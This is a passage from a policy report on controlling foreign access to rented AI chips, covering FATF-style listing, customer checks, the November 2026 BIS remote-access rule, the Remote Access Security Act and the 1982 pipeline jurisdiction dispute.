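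There is less evidence on legal reform, but it supports the same conclusion. The political scientist Julia Morse, whose 2019 study also found a fall of 15% to 16% in bank inflows, reported that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing in line with FATF's standard. At least ten countries, including Nigeria, South Africa and Algeria, left the grey list between October 2025 and October 2026. Monaco joined it in June 2024, and by mid-October 2026 FATF had found its action plan substantially complete, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). FATF removed Monaco two weeks later. The pressure does not always work quickly, though. FATF put Vietnam on notice for slow reform the same day it removed Monaco, according to Ghosh and Strohecker's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (2026).

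### New laws, old crimes

Passing a law is easier than enforcing it. In its own 2022 review, FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% a decade earlier, but that many still struggled to prosecute large cross-border cases or to stop criminals from hiding behind shell companies. Shell companies would be at least as much of a problem for compute. Lagarda and Verastegui note that their results concern financial flows and compliance, and do not show that listing reduces money laundering. They also cite an argument by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance. In such a cycle, a government under pressure copies the required law and passes its review but lacks the staff to enforce it.

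A compute body with a high threshold could review compliance more thoroughly than FATF can. FATF's assessors have to judge whether thousands of banks, lawyers and estate agents are doing their job, whereas a country may have only a handful of data centres that can train a frontier model. Reviewers could therefore check every large contract instead of a sample. This advantage would shrink considerably with a threshold as low as the 760 H100s in the American rule on remote access.

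The financial system also shows that customer checks can be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022. Banks cut costs by leaving risky countries altogether, a practice known as de-risking, which can make it harder for law-abiding small exporters to get paid and migrants to send money home. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research by De Koker and colleagues that associates grey-listing with lower development aid and less lending from multilateral institutions. Countries that lose this money may need it to hire the supervisors FATF wants.

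A compute list would cause equivalent harm to fewer people, but a university in Kuala Lumpur that rents 50 chips could still suffer if its supplier left Malaysia to avoid trouble. Exempting small customers would not help if the supplier closed the whole data centre.

### What would replace the dollar

A bank in a small country often has no direct access to the American payment system. To pay a supplier in dollars, it needs a correspondent account at a larger bank that can clear the payment. The larger bank may earn little from the relationship and risks a heavy fine if the money turns out to be illicit, so closing the account can be sensible when the small country is put on the grey list. Morse calls this "market enforcement". It harms the country quickly because companies need to make payments every day.

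A compute body would need something that data centres depend on as much as banks depend on their correspondent accounts, and there are several candidates.

| What others could withhold | How soon it would hurt | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | within a year or two, as the existing ones fall behind | smuggling; rival chips |
| Repairs and spare parts | gradually, as machines fail | stockpiles; parts from idle machines |
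| Software updates and support | slowly, since installed software keeps running | open-source tools; local engineers |
| Network links abroad | at once for foreign customers, hardly at all for local ones | other routes; physical delivery of data |
| Loans and insurance for data centres | when the operator next wants to expand | state funding |

New chips are the strongest of these. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. An agreement among the few governments that host the chip companies could therefore cover the supply. Stockpiling chips would help only for a short time. If frontier training runs double in size every 6 to 12 months, the rate Egan and Heim gave in 2023, a data centre just large enough for such a run today would have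 only a quarter to a sixteenth of the capacity needed two years later.

The data centre can still do harm after it falls behind, because its existing chips keep working and better algorithms will get more out of them. That may be acceptable if the aim is to keep a rival behind, but a safety regulator worried about a particular dangerous capability would have gained little.

Cutting off network links would work faster and would most affect data centres that depend on foreign customers, as many in Malaysia do. But the same cables carry a country's ordinary internet traffic, so governments would have to block individual data centres, and customers could disguise where their traffic was going.

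The analogy is also weak because chip sellers have less reason than banks to cut off a listed country on their own. Thousands of foreign banks decide separately whether to keep a client, and many would rather lose the business than risk a fine. A chip company has far more to lose from giving up a whole country, and Nvidia fought the caps in the AI Diffusion Rule. Chip sellers are therefore unlikely to go beyond what the law requires, and governments would have to order each refusal through their export controls. Governments would have more control over who suffers, but a listing would have little effect until they agreed to act on it. Lenders might respond to a listing without such an order, as banks do. A data centre can cost billions of dollars, and a lender that expects a listed country to lose its chip supply may charge more or stay away.

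Rival chips would weaken the threat of exclusion long before they matched American ones. Suppose an operator can buy as many rival chips as it likes, and they deliver a fraction *r* of the computing power it would get from American chips for the same money. If excluded, it loses 1 − *r* of its new capacity. At *r* = 0.25 it loses three quarters, but at *r* = 0.8 it loses only a fifth, which it may prefer to years of audits. Leaving the dollar is harder than changing chips, since a company's suppliers and lenders also have to accept another currency, while an operator that changes chips mainly has to adapt its software.

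Belfield thought in 2024 that home-grown alternatives were years if not decades away. Chinese companies already make AI chips, so the outcome depends on how quickly they can improve them and produce enough to export. A new organisation would have little time in any case. FATF published its first list of uncooperative countries in 2000, eleven years after it was founded, and its current round of evaluations will take nearly six years. A compute body that moved at this pace might finish its first reviews after the threat behind them had faded. Supporters could answer that the laws would remain, and that governments have their own reasons to know who is training powerful models on their territory. Belfield expects countries with strict rules to resent "compute havens", the equivalent of tax havens, and they would have reason to do so whichever chips the havens used.

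### With China or without it

The United States and China both belong to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). Both want to catch money launderers, and neither sees FATF as a way to hold back its own economy. A compute body would have to choose between preventing dangerous training runs and denying compute to China. If it chose safety, it would be incomplete without China, because a dangerous training run there would escape all its checks. But China could not belong to a body meant to deny it compute, since it would have to help identify its own companies and would learn how the other members catch evaders.

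Supporters of a universal body argue for it on grounds of fairness as well as coverage. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, as saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Participation has been patchy so far. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* cites a survey of 40 countries in which only six had signed all five main international declarations on AI safety. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. In a commentary reported by ChinaTechNews' *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026), Liao Fan, who directs an institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, calls for shared security rules centred on the UN and an end to exclusive blocs in chips and computing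 hardware. Washington would find either proposal hard to accept.

The case for a smaller club is mostly practical. Belfield grants that a forum with all the main AI powers would reduce the temptation to undercut each other on safety, but he thinks a body of American allies is more likely because of hostility between Washington and Beijing, Chinese anger at the chip controls, and Western fear of espionage. Such a club would also include the chip makers. The countries left out would have good reason to call this unfair, and Belfield expects large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to object if their access depended on rules that others had written. He replies that the existing controls already shut some countries out, and that his agreement would at least offer them a way to regain access.

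American policy rules out a universal body for now, and a body without the United States would lack most of the leverage over chips. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi in February that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI. In a 2025 submission to the UN, the United States called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive". A body limited to a smaller group of countries is a little more feasible. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes the State Department's Jacob Helberg, who is "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but says that talks with other countries about cyber threats, physical infrastructure and deepfakes are under way. Customer checks might fit into such talks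 if Washington saw them as a security measure.

China has meanwhile started its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. The founders include Indonesia and Brazil, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Both are among the five countries for which the United States tightened its chip controls four months later. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes the agreement as promising cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". The article mentions neither customer checks nor reviews of members.

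Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan for WAICO with 14 other AI governance bodies and agreements shortly before its launch. They scored the principles of each by adding up its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2 and the EU's AI Act −2. The Western-led groups tended to admit countries that shared their values, accepting a small membership in return for cohesion, while WAICO planned to admit any sovereign state and accept vaguer commitments. The scores depend on the researchers' reading of official texts, and a founding statement is naturally broader than a finished law. But the result suggests why WAICO is unlikely to produce strict customer checks, since admitting any state on vague terms leaves little basis for expelling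 or even criticising members.

A body could also start small and grow. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds this pattern in several AI initiatives, which a few like-minded countries launched before inviting others. FATF also grew this way, from 16 founding members to 40. It could expand because its rules apply to banks in any country. A compute body whose founding standard barred Chinese customers could hardly invite China later.

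The body's founders could instead keep nationality out of the standard and let each government decide which customers to refuse, as banking rules do. The United States could then run a separate group with its allies to enforce controls against China. The Cold War offers a partial precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the IAEA while Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. But the IAEA did not ask the Soviet Union for the customer lists of companies that the United States wanted to cut off from technology. The United States would have to bar its agencies from using Chinese reports to add companies to the Entity List, and China would have to believe that they would comply.

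## The view that rented compute should stay open

The plans for an American rule, matching allied laws and an international body are all based on the premise that governments should control who rents advanced chips. Much of the technology industry disagrees, and until November 2026 American policy left rentals mostly unregulated. Tan notes that the Biden administration had the authority to place conditions on the remote use of exported chips, but used it only for limited steps in the short-lived AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration at first continued this restraint, hoping to make foreign buyers, including Chinese ones, dependent on American technology.

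Nvidia has been the most powerful corporate supporter of open access. It argues, in Tan's summary, that wide access to American compute ties foreign developers to American products. The company is now in a poor position to make that case. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that senators from both parties questioned Huang on 3 December about chips smuggled into China and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of passing chips on.

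Nvidia had also started to limit its customers' Chinese business before the remote access rule appeared. In early November it reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). This limit is much looser than the government's. If revenue is proportional to chips, a provider with 20,000 H100s could rent 9,800 of them to Chinese customers, about 13 times the rule's threshold. After the rule's text was released, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

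Trade associations and some think tanks have focused on the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring rented compute clearly under export controls. ITI, which represents large technology companies, wrote that the bill could harm American competitiveness and needed refining "at a minimum". It also wanted Congress to ensure that BIS could enforce its existing controls before making sweeping changes. According to American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, such a law would probably slow foreign adversaries but also limit AI development in the United States.

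### The off switch

Heim and Egan, who designed the 2023 customer-check scheme, make the most careful version of the argument. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023), they told BIS that renting gives a government finer control than selling does. A few advanced chips in China would matter little on their own, but a buyer can combine chips from many small purchases into a cluster, and the seller can no longer prevent this. The first three columns below follow their comparison, and the last names the condition that each advantage of renting depends on.

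| What a government wants to control | Chip sold abroad | Rented chip | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | first destination only | provider can refuse customers by location | the customer's stated location is true |
| User | first buyer only | provider can repeat its checks during the contract | the checks find the real owner |
| Use | no control after the sale | provider can measure the amount of computing | the amount is a fair guide to the risk |
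| Duration | no control after the sale | provider can end access at any time | someone gives the order |

Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), of the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, made the case more bluntly in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, a few days before BIS released its rule. They argue that when Chinese laboratories rent chips outside China, American companies take the profits, and the United States can watch what the laboratories do and cut them off "almost instantly".

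Tan also argues that Washington can cut off rented compute only once, so doing it early gives up a threat that might be more useful later if Chinese AI became more dangerous. While access stays open, American intelligence agencies may learn something, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. How much they learn is not public, and Tan treats the value of this intelligence as an open question.

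### Who is watching, and what the customer keeps

The monitoring argument is weakest where Chinese companies rent. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent there because they know Washington can collect more intelligence inside the United States. This is an inference, and there is little information about Chinese rentals in American data centres. If it is right, customers with something to hide have already chosen the data centres that American officials can monitor least.

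Cutting off rented compute abroad is also slower than Patel and colleagues suggest. Under the remote access rule, data centres have 90 days to get a licence for Chinese customers they already serve, and a foreign owner that needs no more chips might keep serving them even after that deadline.

Cutting off a customer also does not take back a model it has already trained. Tencent's deal with a Japanese provider was for 15,000 B200 chips. Working at 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 10^26 operations in 90 days, the level at which President Biden's 2023 order required reports on training runs. If the provider cut Tencent off on day 91, Tencent would still have the finished model and could copy it to servers in China. It would lose the chips for training its next model, and perhaps for serving millions of users, so the threat of a cutoff could still influence Tencent. But a government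 that waits for proof that a model is dangerous before cutting off access will be too late to contain that model. This reply does not depend on a forecast of Chinese behaviour, since it follows from the fact that a trained model is a set of files.

Defenders of open renting answer that many customers are too small to matter. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train systems for finance and science. Tan reports the argument that this many chips is enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That seems right for the frontier of 2026. But if the chips were B200s, they would come to nearly seven times the BIS threshold. They could also perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, not far short of the usual estimate for GPT-4. Whether such a customer is too small to matter depends on whether the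 aim is to keep China from the frontier or to deny it useful systems generally.

Until November, whether Washington would ever cut off access to rented compute was a matter of judgement. China might retaliate, as it did in 2025 when the United States extended its export controls to Chinese majority-owned subsidiaries. Beijing then restricted rare earth exports, although American tariffs were part of the reason. China controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing, on which American defence companies rely. Opponents of cloud controls cite the risk of retaliation as a reason to leave renting alone. It is equally a reason to doubt that renting gives Washington leverage, because a threat to cut off access won't restrain China if carrying it out would do the United States too much harm. The remote access rule is now some evidence that Washington will accept the risk of retaliation.

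Supporters of controls also argue that an open rental market reduces Washington's leverage rather than increases it. A Chinese company that can rent the best American chips in Malaysia has less need to import weaker ones, so Washington gets less in return for an export licence. Closing the rental market would make those licences more valuable. Tan suggests that Congress could get part of this benefit by giving BIS authority over rentals without requiring BIS to use it. Both sides are guessing how Beijing bargains, with little evidence.

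### What cut-off customers do instead

Heim and Egan think a blanket ban would encourage China to develop its own capabilities, besides driving customers to countries with lighter rules. Patel and colleagues claim, more modestly, that open renting leaves China "(even slightly)" less motivated to use Chinese chips. Tan warns that if screening customers becomes expensive, some data centre owners in other countries may buy Chinese hardware to avoid it, though Chinese suppliers currently have few AI chips to export.

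The reply is that Beijing wants its own chips whatever the rental rules are. There is decent evidence for this. While renting was still allowed, the Chinese government was already requiring technology companies to use more domestic chips, responding coolly to the offer of Nvidia's H200, and reportedly considering its own import restrictions.

But the companies don't necessarily want what the government wants. Alibaba and ByteDance rented American chips abroad, presumably because those chips were better for their work. Without that option, they may put more of their money and engineering effort into chips from Chinese makers, which need demanding customers to improve. The evidence on Beijing's policy doesn't show how large this effect would be. Customers who can no longer rent could also buy smuggled chips, which no provider can shut off. Patel and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia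 chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have already ended up in China.

Some drawbacks of the new rule have appeared within weeks. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relays reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks have paused loans for related projects. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Such sales are a problem for anyone who values the ability to cut off rented compute. The resale may need an American licence, but a chip sold from a known data centre into the second-hand market is harder to track than one that stays there with a Chinese tenant.

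SemiAnalysis argues that restricting rented compute could also hurt American start-ups, an effect that export-control debates often omit. These start-ups build on models and software that Chinese laboratories publish openly, and the laboratories do much of that work on rented American chips. Supporters of controls see the same models as a commercial threat because they let Chinese companies compete with American developers that have spent billions on their own. The models could plausibly both help the start-ups and hurt the developers.

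### What the checks would cost

Many cloud and hosting companies object even to rules that would not bar any customers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) gave the fullest statement of this objection in a comment asking the Commerce Department to withdraw the customer-check rule proposed that January. The coalition's members include cloud providers, data centres, web hosts and domain name registrars, most of them small or medium-sized.

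The coalition first objected to the scope of the proposal, which applied to any service on which a customer can run software that is "not predefined", a phrase the draft did not explain. The coalition feared this could include blogging platforms, cloud storage and virtual private networks. A provider also could not limit its checks to foreigners, because it has to verify everyone's identity to learn who is foreign.

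Commerce had estimated that a check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition countered with a 2022 survey of banks, which reported 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 per review. A provider with 1,000 new accounts a year, the top of the department's range, would pay $39,000 by the official estimate and between $500,000 and $4.5 million by the banks' figures. Banks check much more than a cloud company would have to, so their figures are probably too high for this rule. But $39 looks too low for a corporate customer with owners in several countries. One coalition member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million just to set up a programme.

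The coalition also argued that the rule would reduce trust. It said that law-abiding people have good reasons to withhold their home addresses, particularly under repressive governments, and that some would give false details or move to foreign providers. Those providers would have lower costs and might be more open to pressure from other governments, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. The coalition offered no measurement of how many customers would leave.

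The best evidence for this view concerned effectiveness. In September 2023, a committee that advises the president on telecommunications security concluded that identity checks on foreign customers were unlikely to reduce abuse by hackers and might cause friction with allies. It also expected the checks to enlarge the market in stolen identities. This evidence is persuasive about hackers, who need only a cheap account for a short time, but it applies poorly to AI training, because a developer can't rent 20,000 chips for three months with a stolen credit card.

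The same comment weakens the argument that governments can rely on measuring use. The coalition told Commerce that providers "do not have the means to monitor customer workloads" and would have to take the customer's word about any AI training. This objection does not apply to Heim and Egan's measure of use, which comes from billing records. But if providers cannot see the workloads themselves, as the coalition says, they can hardly promise to show Washington what Chinese laboratories are doing.

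### Checks without a ban

Heim and Egan therefore oppose blanket bans, as the industry does, but support customer checks. Their proposal now set a threshold of 10^26 operations, above which providers would check customers and refuse only those on the Entity List. Below it, providers would tell Commerce every six months how much compute they had contracted to each region. A sudden rise in small Chinese orders might mean that a developer was splitting up a large project, or moving minor work abroad to free its chips at home for training. Most of the coalition's complaints about cost do not apply to this scheme, because ordinary uses such as storing family photographs online would never come near the threshold.

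If Tencent had rented its 15,000 chips from an American provider under this scheme, it would have gone through the checks and kept its access unless it was on the Entity List. The remote access rule requires a licence for the same order because of where Tencent is headquartered. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Remote Access Security Act, wants both customer checks and a prohibition because, it says, entities controlled by the Chinese Communist Party have already trained and run models through the cloud. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) argues that export controls must cover remote use because people no longer need to possess a chip to benefit from it.

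Heim and Egan's case for waiting is weaker now than when they made it in December 2023. They judged that existing models had not yet shown risks serious enough for strong restrictions, but models have become far more capable since. They also expected American developers to reach each new generation first and report their safety tests to the government, which could then tighten access before anyone else caught up. The order that required those reports is no longer in force. If access stays open without the reports or customer checks, the government will get little of the warning that their argument relied on.

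The remote access rule is still open for comment. Morrison Foerster urges data-centre operators and chip designers to consider raising concerns, directly or through trade associations, but no association seems to have published a formal comment by early December. A comment based on Heim and Egan's reasoning would ask BIS to let providers keep Chinese customers that are not on the Entity List, in return for regular reports on those customers' identities and compute use. Providers that share the coalition's view of identity checks might not welcome that arrangement either.

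## Whether one country's law can bind foreign providers

The remote access rule depends on the United States having the power to give orders to companies abroad. BIS may have gone beyond the powers Congress gave it. Even if it has not, another country can reject the American claim and tell its own companies to ignore it, as several European governments did in 1982.

### What BIS told cloud companies from 2009

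In October 2008 BIS received a letter asking how the EAR applied to companies that let customers store data or run programs on their computers. BIS (2009) replied in January with an advisory opinion, a letter in which the agency applies its rules to the facts a company describes. According to a summary by the lawyer DeButts (2014), BIS concluded that providing computing capacity was not in itself subject to the EAR, as long as the provider did not also export controlled software or technology. The provider was not responsible for the customer's exports either. If an engineer in Brazil used a server in Texas to design a controlled component and then downloaded the drawings, the server's owner would not be the exporter.

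Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes two later opinions. In 2011 BIS said that cloud companies did not need licences for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data. In November 2014 it found that software was not exported when customers used it through an online storefront without downloading it. Latham & Watkins credit the 2014 opinion with letting online software companies grow quickly, since they did not have to treat every customer's visit as a possible export.

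The opinions were narrow, since each dealt with particular facts and covered the duties of providers, not customers. They also came before anyone was renting 20,000 AI chips at a time. But the gap they left became important once BIS restricted chip exports to China in 2022. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) cites reports that China may be renting 670,000 H100-equivalents, which would increase its access to advanced AI compute by about 60%.

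### Controlling the chip instead of the service

The remote access rule avoids contradicting these opinions by relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the EAR. The Act lets BIS control in-country transfers as well as exports, and counts a change in an item's end use as a transfer. BIS can therefore argue that when a data centre takes on a Chinese customer, its chips have a new end use. On that basis, BIS can require a licence without calling the rental an export.

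The argument is strong for new sales, because export-control agencies have long attached conditions to how a buyer will use an item. A company selling machine tools, for example, may have to make sure that the tools will not be used to make missile parts. The argument is weaker for chips already in place. The Chinese customer never possesses them, and the data centre is still renting out compute, as it did before. If a new customer is enough to change the end use, BIS already had this power when it was telling providers that their service fell outside its rules.

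Members of Congress also spoke as though BIS lacked the power. Senator Dave McCormick, quoted by Latham & Watkins, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors train AI models remotely on advanced chips. BIS could reply that a senator's opinion does not change the meaning of a 2018 statute, and that McCormick was talking about controlling access itself, which the November rule avoids.

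A court may not settle this question soon, because few companies that need advanced chips will want to sue the agency that licenses chip exports. The 2018 Act also exempts most of BIS's work from the usual procedure for challenging regulations. A company would probably have to bring a constitutional claim, show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers, or break the rule and contest the penalty. If a close case did reach court, BIS would be hurt by a 2024 Supreme Court decision that told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

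### Chips that were in use before the rule

BIS has also had to say which earlier deployments were legal. Its licence requirement for chips going to Chinese companies in third countries dates from November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different section of the EAR (Holland & Knight, 2026). When the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, companies asked whether the older requirement had lapsed. BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that it had not.

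By then some companies had presumably bought chips without a licence. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, data centres with such chips do not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing them "until further notice". The EAR forbid anyone to use or service an item they know was exported illegally, so without this reprieve a technician who replaced a faulty fan could have broken American law. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) notes that the reprieve applies to "bona fide" operators whose activities are consistent with the EAR.

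Law firms advised their clients not to rely too much on the reprieve. Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items* discusses it under the heading "Safe Harbor?". BIS also pointed companies to its procedure for disclosing their own violations. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* describes this as a possible sign of more enforcement over past sales.

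The guidance mainly concerned chips that went to Chinese-owned companies. A Japanese provider that bought its own chips and rented them to Tencent had a better defence, because the advisory opinions suggested that renting was legal. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims in the November rule about the legal status of such deployments "significant but contestable". The outcome will probably depend on whom the chips were for. If a Chinese company reserved a whole building's capacity before the chips shipped, BIS could argue that this company was the real end user and that the sale therefore needed a licence. The provider could answer that it was the end user itself, since it owned, housed and ran the chips.

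A foreign provider bound by the law could face civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction, or $1 billion for a $500 million order of chips. Data centres that miss the rule's 90-day deadline face a milder threat, perhaps because BIS would rather negotiate with existing operators than prove in court that they were already breaking the law.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle most of the dispute over BIS's powers by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The House approved its version by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. Senators McCormick, Wyden, Cotton and Coons had introduced a narrower version in December 2025. The table compares the House text (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026) with the Senate text (U.S. Senate, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

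| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access? | any foreign person | governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including companies with an ultimate parent there |
| Access to what? | any item under US export jurisdiction | items on the Commerce Control List, the main US list of sensitive goods and technology |
| By what means? | any network connection | infrastructure as a service only |
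| What must the Secretary of Commerce find? | that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy | that the use has demonstrated such a risk, for example by training a model that makes biological weapons easier to build |
| When does the power end? | no end date | ten years after enactment |

The House version is broader than some of its supporters seemed to think. In the floor debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner said it covered "foreign persons of concern" from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. That limit is in the Senate version but not in the text before the House, which would also let BIS regulate a customer from France.

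IAPS thinks the Senate version is too narrow. It would cover a company that rents bare machines to train a model, but not the same company if it used a managed platform on which the provider also supplies the training software. IAPS wants the Senate to add platform services. The House version seems to go further and cover finished software, which could give BIS clear authority over foreign access to American AI models. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic required a licence to send two models out of the country "in any manner", but it was unclear whether that included using them over the internet. IAPS sees a chance for Congress to define what BIS may do in such cases.

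Either version would let BIS regulate access to chips inside the United States, which the November rule leaves out. BIS could also regulate the rental directly, without having to argue that a new customer changes the end use of an old chip. But neither version would require a licence by itself, because BIS would first have to write regulations.

Both versions apply to items already under American jurisdiction, so they would not bring more foreign-made chips under American law. They would strengthen BIS's position in an American court, but they would not give a German or Malaysian government that rejects American jurisdiction over foreign data centres any more reason to accept it.

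The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, but the annual defence bill now also covers its subject. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that the Senate's draft included the AI Overwatch Act, which is mainly about chip sales. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the act also contains language, backed by McCormick, on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres. The chairman of the Banking Committee agreed on 3 December to attach the act and two other chip bills to the defence bill.

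A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December, and the House could vote on it within days. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). This would be stronger than the Remote Access Security Act, which only gives the department the power to require them. The bill is likely to pass in some form, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

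### Territory, nationality and effects

International law gives a state more freedom to make rules about conduct abroad than to enforce them there. A state may not enforce its law on another state's territory without that state's consent, so BIS cannot send inspectors into a Malaysian data centre unless Malaysia agrees. Even to make a rule about conduct abroad, a state needs a recognised link to that conduct.

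Territory is the firmest basis for jurisdiction, and it lets Malaysia regulate any data centre in Malaysia. Nationality lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. Under the effects doctrine, a state may regulate conduct abroad that has direct and substantial effects at home. American courts developed this doctrine in competition cases, and European courts now use a form of it. The related protective principle covers acts abroad that threaten a state's security, such as forging its currency.

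The German cloud company from the earlier example has 20,000 American-designed chips in Malaysia and rents them to a Singapore start-up with a Chinese parent. Malaysia has authority because the chips are on its territory. Germany has authority over the provider, and Singapore over the customer, because of their nationality. The United States has neither link. American engineers designed the chips in the United States, but they did so before the rental, which is what BIS wants to regulate.

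The effects doctrine supports Washington's claim a little. The start-up might train a model that someone later uses against American computer networks, but several uncertain steps separate the rental from any attack. The protective principle fits better, because BIS justifies the rule by the danger that Chinese companies will support military and intelligence work. That argument is good for a customer with known military ties but much weaker for a company that makes accounting software, yet the rule treats both the same way if their parent companies are in China.

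The American claim therefore depends mostly on the chips. BIS can argue that whoever buys one knows American conditions come with it and can buy something else. This argument is fairly persuasive when the buyer has signed an undertaking about how it will use the chips. But a data centre that bought its chips in 2024 agreed to that year's conditions, and could not have considered one that BIS added two years later.

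### How American law follows goods

One of the two ways the EAR reach goods made abroad is through their American content. For most destinations, the *de minimis* threshold is 25% of a product's value, so a $100,000 machine from Taiwan with $20,000 of controlled American parts would be exempt unless the November rule applied.

The foreign direct product rule can apply even to a product with no American parts. Washington has used it increasingly since 2020, when it invoked the rule to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from Taiwanese chip factories that relied on American equipment. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the rule again, and the defence bill would extend it further. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the bill would bar the use of American technology in exports to China of several chip-making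 tools that are now allowed.

Other governments object that this gives Washington a say in nearly every advanced factory in the world. Under a strict reading of the rule, a Dutch company could need American permission to sell a Dutch machine to a Korean customer. The Chinese government has also called the measures in the defence bill a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, July 2026).

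The EU's data-protection and AI laws apply to many companies outside Europe, so the European position is less absolute than it can sound. Since March 2024 the EU has also required its exporters of some sensitive goods to contractually forbid foreign buyers to resell the goods to Russia. The EU thus tries to control what happens to European goods abroad, but through contracts rather than by declaring the buyer subject to European law.

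### The pipeline dispute of 1982

The best-known test of the reach of American export law began after Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981. President Reagan responded by restricting exports of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. European companies had contracts to supply turbines and compressors for a pipeline the Soviets were building to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 Reagan extended the restrictions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment with American technology under licence, even for contracts they had already signed.

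The European Community protested that the ban violated international law, arguing that goods and technology have no nationality and cannot give a state authority over the people who hold them abroad. Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 to forbid several companies from complying. The French government ordered Dresser-France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors. Dresser-France shipped them in August, and the United States cut it off from American goods and technology the same day. The parent company reportedly also had to block the subsidiary's access to a technical database on a computer in Pittsburgh, an early case of export controls applied to remote access.

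A smaller case produced the clearest legal reasoning. Sensor Nederland, an American-owned Dutch company, had agreed to sell 2,400 strings of geophones (ground-vibration sensors) to a French company that would send them on to the Soviet Union. Sensor said the American ban prevented delivery, and the buyer sued. The president of the district court in The Hague ruled for the buyer in September 1982.

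The judge found that Dutch law governed the contract, and then considered whether international law gave him grounds to recognize the American ban. Nationality did not, because a 1956 treaty between the two countries treated a company formed under Dutch law as Dutch, whoever owned it. The protective principle did not cover an American foreign-policy aim of this kind. He also could not see how a non-American company's sale of goods from outside the United States would have direct and unlawful effects inside it. He therefore ordered Sensor to deliver.

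Reagan lifted the ban in November 1982, after five months, and the pipeline went ahead. American penalties had hurt the companies but could not stop deliveries that the companies' own governments had ordered or encouraged.

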